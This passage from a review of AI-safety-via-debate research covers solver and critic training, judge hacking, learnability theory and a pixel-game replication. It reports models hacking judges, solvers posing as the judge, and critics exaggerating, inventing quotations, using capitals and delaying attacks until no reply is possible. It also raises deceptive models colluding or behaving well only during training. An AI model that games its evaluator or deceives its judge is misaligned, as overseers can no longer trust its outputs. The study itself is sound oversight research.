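That percentage is less certain than it looks because the researchers trained only one model with perfect rewards, compared with three lone solvers and four debate runs. The 95% interval for that model's peak extends down to 75.85%. If that were the true ceiling, debate would have recovered about 66% of the gap. The researchers calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is higher than the lone solver's, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

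The stability is more useful than the extra two points because a developer with no answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, and so can't stop training at the right moment. Stopping late did much less harm with debate.

Slower training may also explain some of this stability. The researchers trained the debate models at a quarter of the learning rate they used for the lone solver, and only half of each batch of training examples trained the solver's solutions. A slower solver would take longer to discover the judge's weaknesses even if the critic had no effect. But accuracy in debate levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed level, and even late in training the solver did not pose as the judge or the critic, as the lone solver had. Slower training alone probably does not explain both results, though a lone solver trained at the lower rate would be a fairer comparison.

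Kenton and colleagues also tried two ways of helping the judge without a critic. First, they showed it two solutions and rewarded the one it preferred. The solver learned to hack these comparisons even faster, because the judge often preferred a solution for reasons other than correctness. In the 2024 experiment, reading two cases side by side had produced much of debate's advantage, but those cases were for opposite answers. Two solutions to a mathematics problem may contain the same mistake, and neither includes any criticism of the other. Second, they made the solver write in short numbered steps, which lowered its peak accuracy and led to worse hacking later.

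### Critics that hack the judge

The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for length. In preliminary runs without word limits, its criticisms grew longer and it won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy then collapsed. When the critic always wins, the solver's reward is near zero whether its answer is right or wrong, so the solver has nothing to learn from.

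The researchers therefore limited the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and penalised it for going over. Kenton and colleagues think hacking the judge is the default result of training by debate unless developers restrict the players. However, a 100-word limit may prevent the critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

Even with limits, the critic often behaved badly. It pointed out steps that the solver had skipped, but it also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Early in training it often admitted that a solution was correct, but later it rarely did. It was prompted to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions, but it got more reward for attacking them.

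A dishonest critic can still be useful because the solver learns from the difference between its rewards for right and wrong answers. Suppose that without a critic, a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, and that a critic's exaggerations cut these rates to 40% and 10%. The judge now rejects most right answers, but the gap between the two rates has only fallen from 40 percentage points to 30, so the solver still has a strong incentive to answer correctly. For this reason, Kenton and colleagues compare the ideal critic to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the truth. They don't mind if the critic lies, as long as the solver learns to give correct answers.

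The critic's way of arguing caused more concern, because some criticisms relied on bold type, capital letters and claims of a catastrophic flaw. The critic has an advantage because it reads the solution before writing, whereas the solver has to prepare for a criticism it hasn't seen. If developers have to restrict the critic to keep the game balanced, some errors may go unchallenged.

The researchers also tested whether the critic could have done better with an incentive to be honest. When rewarded for correctly classifying a fixed set of solutions, the critic learned to do so reasonably well. They then rewarded it for convincing the frozen judge of the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly. A critic can apparently identify the right answers and still struggle to persuade the judge. The researchers think the judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too erratic for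 the critic to learn from.

### A weaker judge

In another test, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems itself. The lone solver hacked this judge very quickly. Adding a critic slowed the decline in the solver's accuracy, and a third turn, in which the solver replied to the critic, slowed it further. With that reply, accuracy nearly matched what the solver had reached with the stronger judge and no reply.

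The reply made no difference with the stronger judge, just as rebuttals made no measurable difference in Elasky and colleagues' debates between untrained models. Rebuttals may matter most when the judge can't check a criticism and the critic has learned to bluff. Against the weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations or accused the solver of misreading the problem, and without the third turn the solver couldn't respond. The solver's replies weren't well argued either, and they too used bold type, capital letters and accusations.

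This result also suggests that training may change when debate is useful. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debates between untrained models beat consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. But during training, a critic helped even a judge that was allowed almost no reasoning.

The researchers also prompted the solver to give wrong answers, and at first it did. One solution included "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". As training went on, the solver stopped following the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as a solver with the normal prompt. This happened with and without a critic, apparently because solving the problem was the easiest way to earn a reward. When the weakened judge faced a critic that was also prompted to mislead, the judge's verdicts got worse, but the solver's peak accuracy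 hardly changed.

This is only a mild test of whether debate could correct a dishonest model, because an instruction in a prompt is easy to train away. A model that had learned to deceive might behave well during training for its own reasons. It might also cooperate with its other copy to fool the judge. Kenton and colleagues assume the model is not yet misaligned enough to do this when training begins.

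### When the judge gets worse but the answers get better

At around the same time, another team trained a solver and a critic on mathematics, with similar results for the solver but worse results for the judge. The solver and critic were both a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, and the judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. By the end of training, the solver was more accurate with a critic than without one, but less accurate than with perfect rewards.

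But the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In a longer version of the debate, it learned to say at first that the solution looked correct, then attack it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. After the first 50 training steps, the weak judge rejected more and more correct answers, yet the solver's accuracy kept rising. This may be because a judge that rejects most right answers can still reward them more often than wrong ones.

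The team ran each method only once, and it had spent more effort improving the prompts for debate than those for the lone solver. When it used the Qwen3 model as the judge, debate had no clear advantage, probably because that judge could already classify nearly all the solutions correctly. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the other team's problems were too easy. That team's model could solve and check most of them before training, so to leave room for improvement, the team had to limit how much the model could write. The other team's critics could also write several times as much per turn as the 50 to 150 words that Kenton and colleagues allowed. Nobody has tested whether shorter criticisms would have prevented the judge's decline in that experiment.

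### Does the critic have to be trained?

Training runs are expensive, so in 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment used a cheaper substitute. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question and 50 criticisms of each solution. A weaker model gave its confidence in the solution after reading each criticism. The researchers could then work out which solution a strong solver would choose if it expected a strong critic.

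| Solution | Judge's confidence without a critic | After the most damaging criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong but polished | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Right but clumsy | 0.80 | 0.60 |

A solver that only has to convince the judge picks the polished solution, but if it will also face criticism, it picks the clumsy one because that solution holds up better.

The experiment used 28 questions of three kinds: programming problems, abstract puzzles and formal proofs. On the programming problems, picking the solutions that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy without a critic but raised it with one. A critic also reduced judge hacking on the proofs. On the puzzles, accuracy rose by about 20 points even without a critic. Adding a reply from the solver helped with the programming problems and the puzzles but lowered accuracy on the proofs, where letting the solver reason for longer worked better.

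Choosing the most damaging criticism instead of an ordinary one made almost no difference. This seems to conflict with preliminary tests by Kenton and colleagues, in which replacing the trained critic with a frozen one gave results no better than using a solver alone. The difference may lie in the method, since Arcadia Alignment in effect picked the best of at most 20 solutions at a time. That can find a solution that happens to exploit a critic's weakness, but it can't teach the solver a trick that works on every question. Training might, which would make a critic that never changes an easy target. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges this limit, and its estimates for the strongest critics were too noisy to detect a small benefit. The critics also had no hidden reasoning, so they often listed several false flaws before finding a real one, which may have made the judge suspicious.

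### Whether training finds the honest strategy

The theorems about debate describe the best strategies but do not establish whether training will find them. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a learning problem. In its model, the advisers have to learn what the judge accepts from one verdict at a time, and they are never told the true answers.

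Lechner and colleagues prove that in some cases, advisers that try to beat each other never learn to give the right answers, while advisers that cooperate learn after a fixed number of mistakes. Cooperating advisers can choose the arguments that will teach them most about the judge, which an adviser that plays only to win has no reason to do.

Lechner and colleagues' result about errors is more worrying. With ordinary labelled examples, a good learner's error rate eventually approaches the share of labels that are wrong. They show that in debate it can stay several times higher than the share of wrong verdicts. For any number *d* above 1, there are problems on which a learner makes at most *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, but a number proportional to *d* × *k* when the judge gives *k* wrong verdicts. These are worst cases, and errors may multiply less on real tasks, but they are a reason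 not to assume that a judge with a 2% error rate will produce a model with a 2% error rate.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained agents to play prover-estimator games, a form of debate in which the opponent gives odds instead of raising objections. The agents did not reach the honest strategies recommended in theory. Some exploited the estimator's weaknesses, and others settled into exchanges that conveyed no useful information.

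### The pixel game, eight years later

The clearest evidence about why debate helps comes from a new version of the 2018 pixel game. In the original, Irving and colleagues trained the judge on randomly chosen pixels and then froze it. Even when the judge saw four pixels instead of six, debate raised its accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%. Accuracy rose only to 59.7% when the lying program did not have to name its digit in advance. They compared debate only with random pixels, so the experiment could not show whether a lone adviser would have done as well.

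Other researchers filled this gap in August 2026. They divided each image into 36 squares and showed the judge four. In the consultancy, one program named what the image showed and chose all four squares. In the debate, an opponent chose two of them. The researchers used pictures of handwritten digits, clothing, and animals and vehicles, along with versions altered to remove the simplest statistical clues. They also varied how well the programs played, from choosing squares at random to always making the best possible move against the judge. As in the mathematics experiments, their main measure was how often the first program's own answer was right.

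The lone program's accuracy against a frozen judge fell as its play improved, by 3.1 points on the easiest of the six image sets and by 22.8 points on the hardest hit. The program improved by finding the rare combinations of squares that made the judge confident of a wrong answer. With an opponent, accuracy changed little, ending between 4.0 points lower and 1.8 points higher than it started.

But debate hardly improved on the starting point, never beating it by more than 2.9 points. The starting point involved no skilful play, since the program just gave the answer that the judge favoured on average over all 58,905 ways of revealing four squares. The opponent prevented the program from exploiting the judge's errors but did little to help the judge recognise more images.

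The researchers then trained the judge during the game, so that it learned how the programs chose their squares. The judge also saw which answer the programs claimed was right.

| With a trained judge | Consultancy | Six versions of debate |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 94% | 88% to 94% |
| Altered clothing pictures | 75% | 65% to 76% |

Consultancy now did about as well as the best form of debate. The judge had learned to believe the program's claim most of the time, while catching enough lies to keep the program mostly honest. Longer debates, in which the two programs took turns choosing single squares, did worse than shorter ones, and the researchers could not explain why.

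Debate's advantage disappeared once the judge learned to use the game properly. It should have survived if the complexity argument explained most of it. Its disappearance suggests that debate mostly protected a judge that the adviser could otherwise exploit. The mathematics results also fit this explanation. The critic mainly kept the judge's verdicts from getting worse, and an extra reply helped only when the judge was weak and the critic had learned to bluff.

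The pixel game is a limited test of the complexity argument, though. Four squares allow only a short exchange, and the programs could show evidence but not explain it. In a debate, half of the evidence came from a program trying to undermine the answer. Random squares often contain useful clues, whereas random lines from a book would rarely answer a question about it. A better test would use problems that a trained judge can't solve even with one adviser's best explanation, and would check whether more turns help.

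Training the judge also requires knowing the right answers. Debate is meant to work without those answers, so Irving and colleagues kept their judge frozen. In 2023, Anthropic planned to train a judge on questions with known answers, then freeze it before using it on new ones. Such a judge would probably make fewer errors, but nobody could measure the remaining errors on questions without known answers, and the advisers would still be trained against a judge that made them.
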